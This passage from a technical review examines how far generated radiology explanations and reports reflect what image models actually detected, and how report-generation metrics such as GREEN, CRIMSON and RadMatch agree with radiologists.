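The evidence for faithfulness is weaker. The supervised system, which Rio-Torto and colleagues regard as plausible but unfaithful, does best on both covering measures. The comparison is imperfect because each column uses a different classifier, and one classifier's predictions may change more easily than the others'. More than 90% of predictions change in every column, so it would also help to know how many change when the program covers boxes of the same size elsewhere.

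The second row compares the words with the classifier's predictions most directly, and all three scores are very low. This is partly because rare kinds of evidence count as much as lung opacity, but the scores still offer little support for the claim that the text reports what the classifier detected. The differences between the systems are also too small to matter, since the score had a standard deviation of about 1.2 over three training runs with five stored sentences.

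The last row suffers from leakage, because the explanations often name the diagnosis.

A more basic problem is that the losses are computed on embeddings, but people read only the words decoded from them. Suppose two X-rays get slightly different embeddings that both decode to "left basilar opacity, likely atelectasis". The image generator could draw a small opacity from one and a large one from the other, and the classifier could match both to their originals. The losses would then reward the explanations for information about size that readers never get. The generated image also doesn't have to look like an X-ray, as long as the classifier responds to it in the right way.

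The design limits this risk in two ways. The plausibility loss keeps the embeddings close to those of real sentences, and the decoder reproduces real sentences well, with a BLEU-4 score of 85.9 out of 100. But the decoder may do worse on generated embeddings. A direct test would be to decode an explanation into words, encode those words again, and generate the picture from the new embedding. If the classifier's features and prediction still matched the original, that would show that the information is in the words themselves.

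An experiment with simpler language suggests that the covering test can miss errors in an explanation's wording. Rio-Torto and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the stored sentences for readers without medical training, then trained another version on the results. One of its explanations used "widened areas" instead of "basilar opacity" and "barely visible" instead of "atelectasis or scarring". CheXagent found the diagnosis in 64% of the explanations, down from 90%, yet covering the evidence still changed 91% of the predictions, almost the same share as before. Rio-Torto and colleagues suggest that the simplified text still described locations well enough for CheXagent to place its boxes. If so, an explanation can pass the covering test by identifying the right part of the lung while misdescribing what is there.

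*CXR-LanIC* (2025) represents each X-ray by how strongly it activates 5,000 learned patterns, of which 15 to 30 are active in a typical image. It computes each diagnosis as a weighted sum of these patterns, so a program can calculate exactly how much each one contributed to the prediction. The patterns had no names when the paper appeared, and the plan was to have Claude Sonnet 4.5 describe each one from example images and report excerpts. The contributions would remain exact, but a radiologist would still have to check that the names were accurate, for example whether a pattern called "enlarged cardiac silhouette" responds to the outline of the heart.

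## How do systems write whole radiology reports, and does a report explain a diagnosis?

A model trained on MIMIC-NLE writes one sentence about one diagnosis, while a report generator writes the whole findings section of a radiology report and often the impression too. Some early researchers built report generators to make a classifier's decisions understandable, but most recent projects aim to save radiologists time. The texts look much the same either way. The findings in a generated report can justify a diagnosis, but they may have little to do with how a program arrived at a label, because the generator is trained to produce text that resembles what radiologists write.

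### Early systems that joined labels, text and attention

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2017) trained *MDNet* to write pathology reports about microscope images of bladder tissue. A pathologist had described 1,000 images from 32 patients. Each description covered five features of the cells, such as how crowded they were, and ended with one of four conclusions: normal, low-grade, high-grade or insufficient information. MDNet uses the conclusion as a class label for its image network and the full description as training text for an LSTM. For each word, MDNet also produces an attention map showing which parts of the image had the most weight.

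MDNet's reports gave the right conclusion 78.4% of the time, compared with 74.4% for the best ordinary captioning system. This lead is uncertain because the test images came from only six patients. MDNet writes the five descriptions and the conclusion as six separate tasks, each starting from the same image features, so the wording of the descriptions has no influence on the conclusion, even though the reports look like reasoning from evidence to diagnosis. Training on descriptions may still have improved the features that the tasks share.

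TieNet, one of the three systems that Kayser and colleagues later trained on MIMIC-NLE, does feed its text into the classifier. As Wang, Peng and colleagues (2018), in *TieNet*, describe it, an LSTM writes a chest X-ray report with an attention map for each word. The system condenses the LSTM's hidden states into one vector, in which some words count more than others. It uses the same word weights to merge the attention maps into a single map, which selects the image features. The classifier receives both the text vector and the selected features. Training minimises a weighted sum of the classification loss $L_C$ and the report loss $L_R$:

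$$L=\alpha L_C+(1-\alpha)L_R$$

On hand-labelled X-rays from another source, TieNet's average AUC was 0.798, compared with 0.741 for an earlier classifier that used only the image. The text may have helped, but the LSTM's hidden states also carry image features, so the classifier can use information that never appears in the report. Wang and colleagues conceded that the reports all read well but could describe diseases that were not in the image. In one generated report, TieNet described the opacities in both lungs as "unchanged", although it had received only one X-ray and the radiologist had described them as increasing.

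Gale, Carneiro and colleagues (2018), in *Producing radiologist-quality reports for interpretable artificial intelligence*, started with a trained classifier that detected hip fractures about as well as a radiologist. They froze it and trained an LSTM to describe the fracture from the classifier's last feature maps, with attention over an 8 × 8 grid. The original reports varied too much to imitate well, so a radiologist spent less than three hours labelling all 4,010 fractures by features such as displacement. A program turned these labels into training sentences with a fixed structure and a vocabulary of 26 words.

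The radiologist who had made the labels then checked 200 generated sentences. The sentences described the fracture's character appropriately in 98% of cases, compared with 78% for the original reports, which often left it out. The sentences did worse on location, at 90% compared with 99% for the reports.

Five doctors also scored explanations of 30 fractures from 1 (completely unsatisfactory) to 10 (perfect). The researchers asked them to assume that the diagnosis came from an unknown and untrusted source.

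| Explanation | Average score | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 4.4 | 2–6 |
| Generated sentence | 7.0 | 6–8 |
| Both | 8.8 | 8–9 |

The doctors clearly preferred text to heatmaps, and preferred the two together to either alone. But these scores measure satisfaction, and all 30 cases were real fractures, so the test can't show whether a sentence would have helped anyone notice a wrong diagnosis. An accurate sentence about displacement also doesn't show that the classifier relied on displacement, only that its features contain enough information to describe it.

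### How a current system turns an X-ray into a report

Like most current report generators, Microsoft's MAIRA-2 (Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues, 2024) has an image encoder, an adapter and a language model.

The encoder divides each X-ray into a 37 × 37 grid and computes a vector for each of the 1,369 squares. The language model cannot use these vectors directly because it works with vectors that represent words and parts of words. The adapter, a small four-layer network, therefore projects each image vector into the language model's vector space. The resulting vectors, called visual tokens, go into the prompt among the words.

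The prompt can include more than the current X-ray:

- a side view of the chest
- the previous X-ray and its report
- the reason for the examination, such as a cough and fever
- notes on how the staff took the image and whether the radiologist consulted earlier ones.

These inputs matter because a radiologist's report depends on them too. When Bannur and colleagues withheld the side view and the notes on technique, the F1 score for effusions fell from 71.4 to 64.7.

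The system is then trained on pairs of examinations and reports. The language model learns to predict each next word of the radiologist's text, using the same kind of loss as the bird generator's relevance loss. MAIRA-2 was trained on 510,848 such examples. Training adjusted its adapter and language model but left its encoder fixed.

This loss gives a harmless change of wording and a missed collapsed lung similar weight if they involve similar numbers of words. Many newer systems therefore add reinforcement learning, which scores whole reports. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning*, did this for UniRG-CXR, another Microsoft system. For each X-ray, it generates 16 reports and scores them against the radiologist's. Training makes reports that score above the group's average more likely, so the average serves the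 same purpose as the baseline in Williams's rule. The first reward is

$$R=0.370\,B+0.253\,S+0.377\,G$$

$B$ is the similarity of the wording (BERTScore), $S$ is the agreement between the disease labels that CheXbert extracts from the two reports, and $G$ is the overlap in the medical facts that RadGraph extracts. A later stage adds half of $1/(n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of errors that a language model counts. Removing an error therefore raises the reward more when the report has few errors. Going from one error to none raises $1/(n+1)$ from 0.5 to 1, while going from five to four raises it only from 0.17 to 0.20.

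None of these rewards compares the report with the X-ray, so the reward can fall when the generator describes a real abnormality that the radiologist left out. Such omissions do happen. In one of TieNet's examples, a radiologist confirmed that the image showed a mass and a consolidation missing from the original report.

*Enhancing Visual Reasoning in Chest X-Ray Report Generation Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the training to the reasoning its model writes before the report. Training checks the regions and findings in that reasoning as well as the final text.

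### A box for each finding

MAIRA-2 can also write what Bannur and colleagues call a grounded report. This is a list of sentences, each describing at most one observation, with one or more boxes where a location makes sense. "No pneumothorax" gets no box, and neither does an opacity spread throughout the lungs. MAIRA-2 writes each box as corner coordinates, as the models in GRIT do. Its coordinates lie on a 100 × 100 grid, and it learns separate vocabulary items for horizontal and vertical positions.

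On a private test set from US hospitals, 69% of the sentences that had boxes and agreed with the radiologist's report also had their boxes in the right place. A box counted as correctly placed if at least half of its area fell within the radiologist's boxes for the matching findings. Of all sentences with boxes, only 34% both agreed with the report and had correctly placed boxes.

A box makes a claim quicker to check because the reader knows where to look. It can also make a false claim look precise. Like the boxes in bird explanations, it doesn't necessarily show what led to the description.

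### What the strongest systems achieve

UniRG-CXR led the ReXrank leaderboard for chest X-ray reports in February 2026. On two of the leaderboard's four test collections, it beat the previous best system by more than 50% on the main score. Four radiologists gave its reports an average of 3.92 out of 5, a modest lead over GPT-5 at 3.77. MedVersa, an earlier specialised system, scored 3.56. The radiologists found an average of 0.29 clinically significant false findings and 0.88 significant omissions per UniRG-CXR report, compared with 0.43 and 1.18 for MedVersa. Omissions in UniRG-CXR's reports were about three times as common as false findings.

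Harrison.ai, an Australian company, has a system that drafts reports on mammograms and X-rays of most of the body. In *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) say that they trained it on about 6.5 million examinations and that it was the only system they tested to pass a simulated part of a British radiology exam. They also cite an outside evaluation of its predecessor from 2025, in which reviewers found 65.4% of the system's drafts clinically acceptable, compared with 79.6% of radiologists' reports.

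CT is harder because a scan has hundreds of slices, a small abnormality may appear in only a few of them, and there are fewer public scans with reports to learn from. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Astra*, trained one system for the chest and abdomen on 90,678 scans from five collections. A language model first put the reports into a standard order, removed statements that something was absent, and rewrote comparisons with earlier scans. The system was then trained with reinforcement learning, which rewarded the correct severity, location, appearance and diagnosis of each abnormality, even when worded with synonyms. On CT-RATE, a public collection of chest scans, Astra scored 0.550 for naming the right diseases, compared with 0.421 for a strong system trained only on that collection.

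With the negatives removed, if an Astra report does not mention a pulmonary nodule, the reader cannot tell whether the system found none or failed to describe one.

*Decompose and Describe* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) presents DeCAD, which lists the abnormalities in each body region before describing them. DeCAD reached an F1 score of 52.1% on CT-RATE, against 41.8% for AdaRAG-CT, the best earlier system in the comparison. Such scores are hard to compare between papers, since another paper's table gives AdaRAG-CT a score of 48.0%.

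### Normal templates and missing findings

Most findings are absent from most scans, so radiologists write many nearly identical sentences about normal anatomy. A generator can lower its training loss a good deal by learning these sentences. Suppose 30% of the scans with a certain faint pattern contain a nodule. A well-trained generator would assign a probability of about 0.3 to a sentence reporting a nodule and about 0.7 to the normal sentence. If it always picks the more probable sentence, it will leave out the nodule every time.

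Maye-Lasserre, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?*, call the result template collapse. They tested four existing CT systems and found that a few report patterns accounted for much of the output. One system, CT-CHAT, had the highest BLEU score in the study but mentioned only 3.5% of the rarest findings when they were present, compared with 20.7% of the most common ones. Another never mentioned the rarest findings. Normal cases can also inflate a system's scores. The best-scoring outputs of *MAIRA-1* (2023), MAIRA-2's predecessor, were largely standard-format reports on X-rays without findings.

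The image features may contain more than the report mentions. Wang and colleagues (DeCAD) asked five medical models a yes-or-no question about each of 18 abnormalities and compared the answers with the models' reports on the same scans. In the table, recall is the share of abnormalities present that the model mentioned or confirmed, and precision is the share of its positive statements that were correct. Both are averaged over the 18 abnormalities.

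| Model | Recall, asked | Recall, report | Precision, asked | Precision, report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuluMed-7B | 87.2% | 15.4% | 33.4% | 52.5% |
| CT-CHAT | 85.0% | 18.1% | 22.7% | 37.4% |
| RadSight-8B | 66.8% | 30.9% | 45.1% | 43.9% |
| Lingshu-7B | 59.3% | 5.4% | 27.5% | 28.6% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 27.9% | 12.4% | 33.7% | 39.4% |

The differences in recall are very large, but four of the five models were less precise when asked. Part of the gain therefore comes from answering "yes" more readily. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was still higher for the answers in all five models. Further training on reports narrowed the gap for most of the models but did not close it for any of them.

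*SelfCue* (Liang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small classifier to detect the same 18 abnormalities from the language model's hidden states. It achieved an AUC of 0.848, compared with 0.739 for a program that read the finished reports. Some loss is inevitable, because a sentence usually states that something is present or absent, while a classifier can give a finely graded score. But the loss was largest for rare abnormalities, as one would expect if the normal template were displacing them from the reports.

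Their remedy turns the small classifier's predictions into a cue, such as a note that the scan shows an effusion. The program computes the logits for each next word with and without the cue, then exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde\ell=\ell_{\text{cue}}+\alpha\,(\ell_{\text{cue}}-\ell_{\text{plain}})$$

With $\alpha=1$, a word whose logit is 1 without the cue and 3 with it gets a final logit of 5. On one version of the system, the F1 score rose from 0.395 to 0.481, which includes the gain from the cue itself.

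Maye-Lasserre and colleagues separate detection from writing completely. In their system, CLarGen, a classifier predicts the abnormalities, a search finds reports on similar scans, and a language model writes a new report from both. CLarGen mentions 62.8% of the rarest findings and scores much higher on F1 than the four systems it was compared with, though CT-CHAT has higher precision. The language model never receives the scan. If the classifier predicts a nodule without giving its size or position, any size or position in the report has to come from another patient's report or from the language model's general knowledge. Such details may not match the scan, just as the definitions in the bird experiments fitted the label but not necessarily the picture.

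### Comparisons with scans that the model never received

Models trained on MIMIC-NLE learned to call opacities "new" without an earlier X-ray to compare. *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (2025) describes how report generators pick up such comparisons in the same way. An early example is TieNet, which described opacities as "unchanged". *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors* (2022) gives examples from three later systems, including one that retrieves text from old reports instead of writing its own.

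In *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* (2023), 43.0% of generated reports referred to earlier examinations that the model had not received. Deleting sentences with such references from the training reports reduced the problem by 99.8%, but the F1 score for naming conditions fell by 4.0%, probably because a sentence such as "unchanged small effusion" also contains a current finding. Rewriting it as "small effusion" would keep the finding. *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation* (2024) describes using GPT-4 to make such edits line by line when training a model to prefer reports without invented comparisons.

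Bannur and colleagues instead gave MAIRA-2 the earlier image and report. A version trained without them made comparisons at close to the rate in the radiologists' reports, about 75%, whether or not an earlier examination was available. The full version made far fewer when there was no earlier examination, because its training included cases with and without one.

But an earlier report also gives the model something to copy. Liu and colleagues tested a program that repeats the patient's previous report, and found that GPT-5, GPT-4o and MedGemma barely beat it. UniRG-CXR did clearly better, including when the disease had changed. Bannur and colleagues suspect that MAIRA-2, too, relies on the text it receives as a shortcut instead of making full use of the extra images.

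### Does a report explain the diagnosis?

Doctors already use reports as explanations. If a report describes a patchy opacity at the base of the right lung and concludes that pneumonia is likely, another doctor can look at that part of the X-ray and judge whether the conclusion follows. Gale and colleagues argued that doctors expect this kind of explanation from one another, even though a person's description is often constructed after the decision and may not reflect how it was made. On this view, a generated report that describes the findings correctly is as good a justification as a radiologist's.

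Many generated reports don't explain a diagnosis. MAIRA-2 writes only the findings section, which may contain no diagnosis to justify. When a report does include an impression, its findings may fit several diseases equally well. Template text describing normal findings gives no reason to prefer one abnormal diagnosis to another.

The argument for calling a report an explanation is much weaker if the aim is to understand a classifier. Suppose a hospital runs a pneumonia classifier and a separate report generator on the same X-ray. The classifier predicts pneumonia because of a mark that shows the image came from a portable machine, which staff use for patients too ill to leave their beds. The report generator describes a faint opacity. The description may be true and may support the diagnosis, but a doctor who takes it for the classifier's reason will not learn that the classifier relied on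 the mark.

A single model that writes the findings and then the impression is a better candidate for explaining a diagnosis, because the findings can influence what it writes next. This is only a possibility, and Liu and colleagues do not claim it for UniRG-CXR. They use "multimodal reasoning" to mean combining several kinds of input, and they explicitly exclude step-by-step reasoning and links to image regions. The CT experiments also suggest that a report is not a full record of what a model detected, since answers and hidden states revealed abnormalities that the reports left out. If a model copies "persistent effusion" from last week's report, the phrase looks like an observation of today's X-ray but comes from the earlier text.

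Some recent systems try to base the text more closely on the evidence. *NV-Reason-CT* (2026) used recordings of experts interpreting CT scans, which include supporting observations and doubts that a finished report may omit. Because there were few recordings, they also served as examples for generating synthetic narrations from ordinary reports. A model trained this way may justify its diagnoses better, but it is still imitating the reasons of people who interpreted the scans themselves. In *Decoupling Perception from Generation for Agentic 3D CT Report Generation* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an agent gathers evidence by asking visual questions about the scan, and a separate editor works the answers into the report. A reader with access to those answers could check which one a statement came from, but not what in the scan produced that answer.

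If a model writes its findings first, a researcher could test whether the impression depends on them, as in the example of the grebe's eye colour. The researcher would change "opacity at the right base" to "clear lungs" in the findings and check whether the impression is still pneumonia.

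## How are generated reports checked against experts and against the image?

Developers usually evaluate a report generator by comparing its reports with those that radiologists wrote about the same images. The metrics have improved, from counting shared words to having a language model list the errors. But they only compare texts, so a generator can score well without using the image. To find out whether it used the image, researchers have to change the image and see how the report changes.

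### What one missing word costs

Suppose a radiologist wrote "the lungs are clear and there is no pneumothorax", and two systems produce these sentences:

- "the lungs are clear and there is pneumothorax"
- "no collapsed lung and both lungs look normal"

The first generated sentence reports a possible emergency that the patient does not have, while the second means much the same as the radiologist's sentence. But the first gets an F1 score of 0.94 because it contains eight of the radiologist's nine words, omitting only "no", and adds no others. The second gets 0.35 because it shares only "no", "and" and "lungs" with the radiologist's sentence. BLEU-2, which also compares pairs of neighbouring words, gives them 0.82 and 0. In a 90-word report, omitting the same "no" would lower the F1 score only to 0.99.

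BERTScore, which gives credit for synonyms, handles the second sentence better. But according to *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation*, it may also reward plausible but wrong statements.

### Comparing findings instead of words

Clinical scores compare the findings in the two reports. The simplest uses CheXbert to extract labels from both and computes an F1 score, either for all 14 observations or, as *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation* explains, for five key ones. The missing "no" now affects the score because it changes the pneumothorax label from negative to positive. But the labels do not record side or size, so "large left effusion" and "small right effusion" get the same label.

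RadGraph F1 captures more detail. The RadGraph program turns each report into a graph, with observations and body parts as nodes and the relations between them as edges. As *Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering* describes the score, a node matches if its text and type agree, and an edge matches if its type and both its ends agree. The score is the average of the F1 for nodes and the F1 for edges. Here is an invented example in which the generator names the wrong lung:

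| | "opacity in the left lung" | "opacity in the right lung" | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | opacity, left, lung | opacity, right, lung | 0.67 |
| Edges | opacity–lung, left–lung | opacity–lung, right–lung | 0.50 |
| Average | | | 0.58 |

A report that names the wrong lung can still get more than half the maximum RadGraph score. On whole reports, current chest X-ray systems typically score between 0.15 and 0.49 out of 1, according to *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity*. Part of the shortfall comes from RadGraph's extraction errors, so an accurate report in different words could also score well below 1.

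RadCliQ predicts how many errors radiologists would count in a report by combining BLEU, BERTScore, a CheXbert similarity and RadGraph F1. Its developers fitted the weights to ReXVal, a set of 50 chest X-ray examinations from MIMIC-CXR. Each examination comes with the radiologist's report and four substitutes, which are reports on other patients that closely match it on at least one automatic score. Six radiologists counted the errors in the 200 substitutes.

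### Asking a language model to list the errors

Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, had GPT-4 compare 100,000 pairs of reports and list the differences, then trained a smaller open model on its answers. The model looks for six types of error: a false finding, a missing finding, a wrong location, a wrong severity, an invented comparison with an earlier scan, and a missing comparison. It also judges whether each error is clinically significant. With $m$ matching findings and $e$ significant errors, the score is

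$$\text{GREEN}=\frac{m}{m+e}$$

This formula gives a missed collapsed lung the same weight as a missed nodule. Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026), in *CRIMSON*, weight each abnormal finding by its consequences: 1 if it is urgent, 0.5 if it needs action but not urgently, 0.25 if it needs none, and 0 if it is normal for the patient's age. Leaving aside partly correct findings, the score is

$$S=\frac{C-F}{W}$$

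where $C$ is the total weight of the correctly reported findings, $F$ that of the false ones, and $W$ that of all abnormal findings in the radiologist's report. (A further formula keeps negative scores above −1.) Suppose the radiologist reported a tension pneumothorax, which is urgent, and a nodule, which is not:

| Generated report mentions | GREEN | CRIMSON |
|---|---|---|
| the pneumothorax only | 0.50 | 0.67 |
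| the nodule only | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| the nodule and a moderate effusion that is not there | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| no abnormality | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A CRIMSON score of zero means that the report is no more useful than a template describing a normal chest. Baharoon and colleagues wrote 30 test cases, and three radiologists agreed on how the reports in each should be ranked. CRIMSON matched that ranking in all 30 cases, GREEN in 10 and BLEU in 4. The same team designed the score and the test around the same principles, so this result mainly confirms that the score works as intended.

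CRIMSON ignores normal findings, so it does not penalise a report for omitting an important one. If a doctor orders a CT scan because of a suspected pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung's arteries), "no pulmonary embolism" is the most important sentence in the report. Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026) therefore include normal findings in *RadMatch*. Their program extracts the findings from both reports, pairs them up, grades each difference and counts the errors. It stores every step, so a radiologist can look up why a report lost marks.

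Counting errors is also harder to exploit. When Corbière and colleagues repeated the text of each ReXVal report, GREEN scores rose by an average of 0.08, while RadMatch's error counts hardly changed.

### How closely do the scores agree with radiologists?

The usual measure of agreement is Kendall's tau. Leaving ties aside, it is the share of report pairs that the score and the radiologists rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A value of 0.6 therefore means agreement on 80% of pairs. Corbière and colleagues compiled these values for four sets of reports:

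| Score | ReXVal | RadEvalExpert | RadPref | MetricEval-BodyCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.35 | −0.03 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| BERTScore | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| RadCliQ | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| GREEN | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| CRIMSON | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| RadMatch | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| Radiologists with each other | 0.81 | – | 0.77 | 0.40 |

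The ReXVal column refers to all errors, and the other columns refer to clinically significant ones. RadEvalExpert contains 624 chest X-ray reports from three generators, and RadPref contains 200 written by language models. Corbière and colleagues built MetricEval-BodyCT themselves, and it contains 300 CT reports with errors inserted by a language model.

ReXVal makes the older scores look better than they are. RadCliQ's weights come from ReXVal's own radiologist counts, and its agreement drops from 0.61 on ReXVal to 0.11 on RadEvalExpert. Longer reports also tend to contain more errors, so word count alone reaches 0.59 on ReXVal, slightly more than RadGraph F1. *RadRef* (Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues, 2026) removed most of word count's advantage by comparing only reports on the same X-ray. It counted false and missing findings and ignored ties. BLEU put 45% of pairs in the right order, no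 better than chance, compared with 59% for CheXbert's labels, 65% for RadGraph, 74% for GREEN and 77% for CRIMSON.

RadMatch has the highest agreement on all four sets, though its developers ran the comparison. Much of its lead seems to come from using a capable language model to count errors. When Corbière and colleagues used a single prompt to get the number of significant errors from the same model, agreement was 0.81 on ReXVal, 0.56 on RadEvalExpert and 0.42 on the CT reports. RadMatch's separate steps mainly make the count easier to check. Radiologists who reviewed its decisions agreed that 94% of the errors it counted were errors, but that only 75 of the 100 it labeled significant were significant. They saw each decision before judging it, which may have made them more likely to agree.

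Disagreement among the radiologists limits what these comparisons can show. On the CT reports, their agreement was 0.69 for the total number of errors but only 0.40 for the significant ones. In *TransXplainRRG* (2026), two radiologists put generated reports in the same risk category 55% of the time.

A small test on new reports gave less encouraging results than those in the table. Schwartz and colleagues had two radiologists count the errors in 100 reports from MAIRA-2 and another generator. None of the ten scores tested matched the second radiologist's ranking of the reports by missing findings significantly better than chance. CRIMSON did better on false findings, agreeing with each radiologist about 76% of the time. Given such uneven results, it makes sense that the *ReXrank* (2024) leaderboard lists many scores side by side.

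### Can a generator beat a fixed text?

Corbière and colleagues used RadMatch to compare 10 chest X-ray generators and 13 CT generators with a fixed report that describes every patient as normal. On MIMIC-CXR, the fixed report had 2.53 significant errors per patient. Only three of the ten X-ray generators did better, including CheXagent-2 with 2.08 and MAIRA-2 with 2.28. On IU-Xray, a collection of mostly normal chest X-rays, the best generator had 0.37 errors and the fixed report had 0.38.

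For CT, 38 of 41 results were significantly worse than the fixed report. These generators found some abnormalities, but they reported more unsupported significant findings than correct ones. One of the exceptions was NV-Reason-CT, which made 1.67 significant errors per chest scan, compared with 2.11 for the fixed report.

Some scores do not reveal this problem. Schwartz and colleagues compared MAIRA-2's reports with an empty report. The empty report scored better than MAIRA-2's on 1% to 91% of examinations, depending on which score was used.

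### When the radiologist's report is wrong or incomplete

All of these comparisons treat the radiologist's report as correct. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), reviewing radiologists found an average of 0.03 critical errors per original report and 0.06 per AI report. They often disagreed about which sentences needed correcting. As with the training rewards, a generator scores lower for describing a fracture that the radiologist overlooked. If both reports omit the fracture, comparing them does not reveal the error.

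Corbière and colleagues acknowledge that some of the "unsupported" findings in their CT comparison may be real. But they calculate that, on two of the datasets, 43% to 69% of such findings in the most favourable result would have to be correct for that result to match the fixed report.

RadRef, the score that Schwartz and colleagues developed, does without the radiologist's report. A vision-language model estimates from the X-ray the probability $I$ that each of 69 findings is present. Another program determines whether the generated report asserts the finding, denies it or does not mention it. The report then receives these points for the finding:

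$$s=\begin{cases} I-0.75 & \text{if it asserts the finding}\\ 0.25-I & \text{if it denies the finding}\\ 0 & \text{if it does not mention it}\end{cases}$$

For one X-ray, the estimated probability of an effusion was 0.80. The radiologist's report mentioned the effusion and received 0.05 points, while MAIRA-2's report omitted it and received none. MAIRA-2's report also described a widened mediastinum (the space between the lungs), which had an estimated probability of 0.36, and lost 0.39 points. These are the points before the program weights them by clinical relevance and confidence.

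RadRef put 73% of the ReXVal pairs in the right order, about as many as GREEN, although only GREEN compares the generated report with the radiologist's. RadRef's agreement with radiologists fell when Schwartz and colleagues gave it other patients' X-rays, so it does use the image. But it relies on a vision-language model's reading of the image, and if that model makes the same mistake as the report generator, the mistake raises the report's score.

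### How to write a likely report without the X-ray

The symptoms, the reason for the examination and the earlier report in a generator's prompt all help to predict the next report. If $r$ is the report, $q$ the prompt and $I$ now the image, a model that ignores the image can still learn

$$p(r\mid q)=\sum_I p(I\mid q)\;p(r\mid I,q)$$

Suppose 80 of every 100 patients whose doctors request a "follow-up of effusion" still have an effusion. A model that always writes "small effusion persists" for these patients will be right about the effusion 80 times in 100. Its reports will also use the right terms, so a score based on text will reward them as if the model had examined the X-rays.

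A model can also make specific claims from base rates alone. Corbière and colleagues found that CT-CHAT reported atelectasis for 57% of the chest scans on which the radiologist mentioned it, and for 49% of the others. Merlin, a model for abdominal CT, reported a hysterectomy in 86% of the cases where the radiologist's report described a prostate.

### Swapping one patient's X-ray for another's

In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (June 2026), Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues tested how far answers about chest X-rays depend on the image. They used 2,548 yes-or-no questions, most of which asked whether a finding was present, and changed the image while keeping the question the same. Suppose a model correctly answers "yes" when asked whether an X-ray shows an effusion. The answer should stay "yes" if the X-ray is replaced with one from another patient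 who has an effusion, and change to "no" if the new X-ray is from a patient who has none.

The researchers tested five vision-language models, two language models that received only the question, and a simple classifier that used only the image. The table leaves out the weaker of the two language models. Its last column covers questions that require the image and shows balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on "yes" and "no" cases. Always giving the same answer scores 50% on this measure.

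| System | Correct answers kept, same finding | Correct answers changed, opposite finding | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | 82% | 60% | 66% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 78% | 54% | 63% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 74% | 48% | 61% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 76% | 54% | 57% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 86% | 15% | 49% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| MedGemma-27B-text, no image | 100% | 0% | 53% |

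LLaVA-Med, a medical model, received the X-rays and answered "yes" to every question. Mistral changed about as many answers when the finding stayed the same (14%) as when it was reversed (15%), so its answers did not depend on the finding. The other three vision-language models clearly used the image, but when a new X-ray called for the opposite answer, they left about half of their originally correct answers unchanged.

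Ordinary accuracy did not show these differences. MedGemma-27B-text answered 55% of all the questions correctly without any image, more than LLaVA-Med or Mistral. On 452 questions about findings that were always present, answering "yes" every time would have scored 100%. MedGemma-27B-text scored 92% on them, more than any of the three models that used the image.

Swapping X-rays changes more than one finding, because the new patient may also have a pacemaker or the new image may be of a different kind. The pattern was the same when all the X-rays showed the chest from the same direction, which rules out part of this concern. The pattern was also the same on a second collection, CheXpert.

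Replacing the image with random noise or a photograph of a cat is a less informative test. Given these inputs, the three models that used the image answered "no" whenever they answered a question about a finding, so their accuracy depended on how many of the correct answers were "no".

Lotfinia and colleagues also blacked out the region that a radiologist had marked as showing the finding. This changed 18% to 34% of the three models' correct answers, compared with 10% to 15% when a region of the same size elsewhere was blacked out. The models' figures fall between those of two radiologists, who changed 38% and 13% of their own correct answers to questions about X-rays when the marked region was hidden. Answers can stay correct because the rest of the image can contain enough evidence, and because the marked regions are imperfect. One radiologist judged that only 50 of 100 covered the main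 location of the finding.

The radiologists were still far more accurate, scoring 86% and 82% on a balanced set of 200 cases, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%. All the systems were open-weight models, so the results may not hold for the strongest commercial ones. The systems also did not write whole reports, which would additionally require selecting what to mention.

### Do medical heatmaps show what the answer depended on?

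Some systems display a heatmap with their answer, and a bright patch over the heart can make a finding of "enlarged heart" look well founded. *Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, July 2026) checked such heatmaps, most of them attention maps, in three ways.

The researchers compared the brightest areas with boxes that radiologists had drawn on 637 X-rays, and with control boxes that they had moved or resized. For the basic version of MedGemma-4B, the brightest areas overlapped less with the radiologists' boxes (0.037) than with the control boxes (0.042 to 0.052).

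Radiologists traced the exact shape of the abnormality in 643 examples. No heatmap from a vision-language model had more than 22% of its total brightness inside the traced outline.

The program covered each of 256 small patches of the image in turn and recorded how much the model's preference for its answer fell. It then checked whether preference fell more for patches that were brighter in the model's heatmap. The correlation was slightly negative for the three versions of MedGemma (−0.05 to −0.17) and for Qwen3-VL-8B (−0.12). It was positive for LLaVA-Rad (0.14), but that model gave the same answer without the image 99% of the time, so the heatmap had almost no effect to match.

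Every vision-language model whose heatmaps Sadanandan and Behzadan examined failed at least one of three tests. They report that two ordinary classifiers trained on chest X-rays passed all three, and conclude that the tests can identify a good heatmap.

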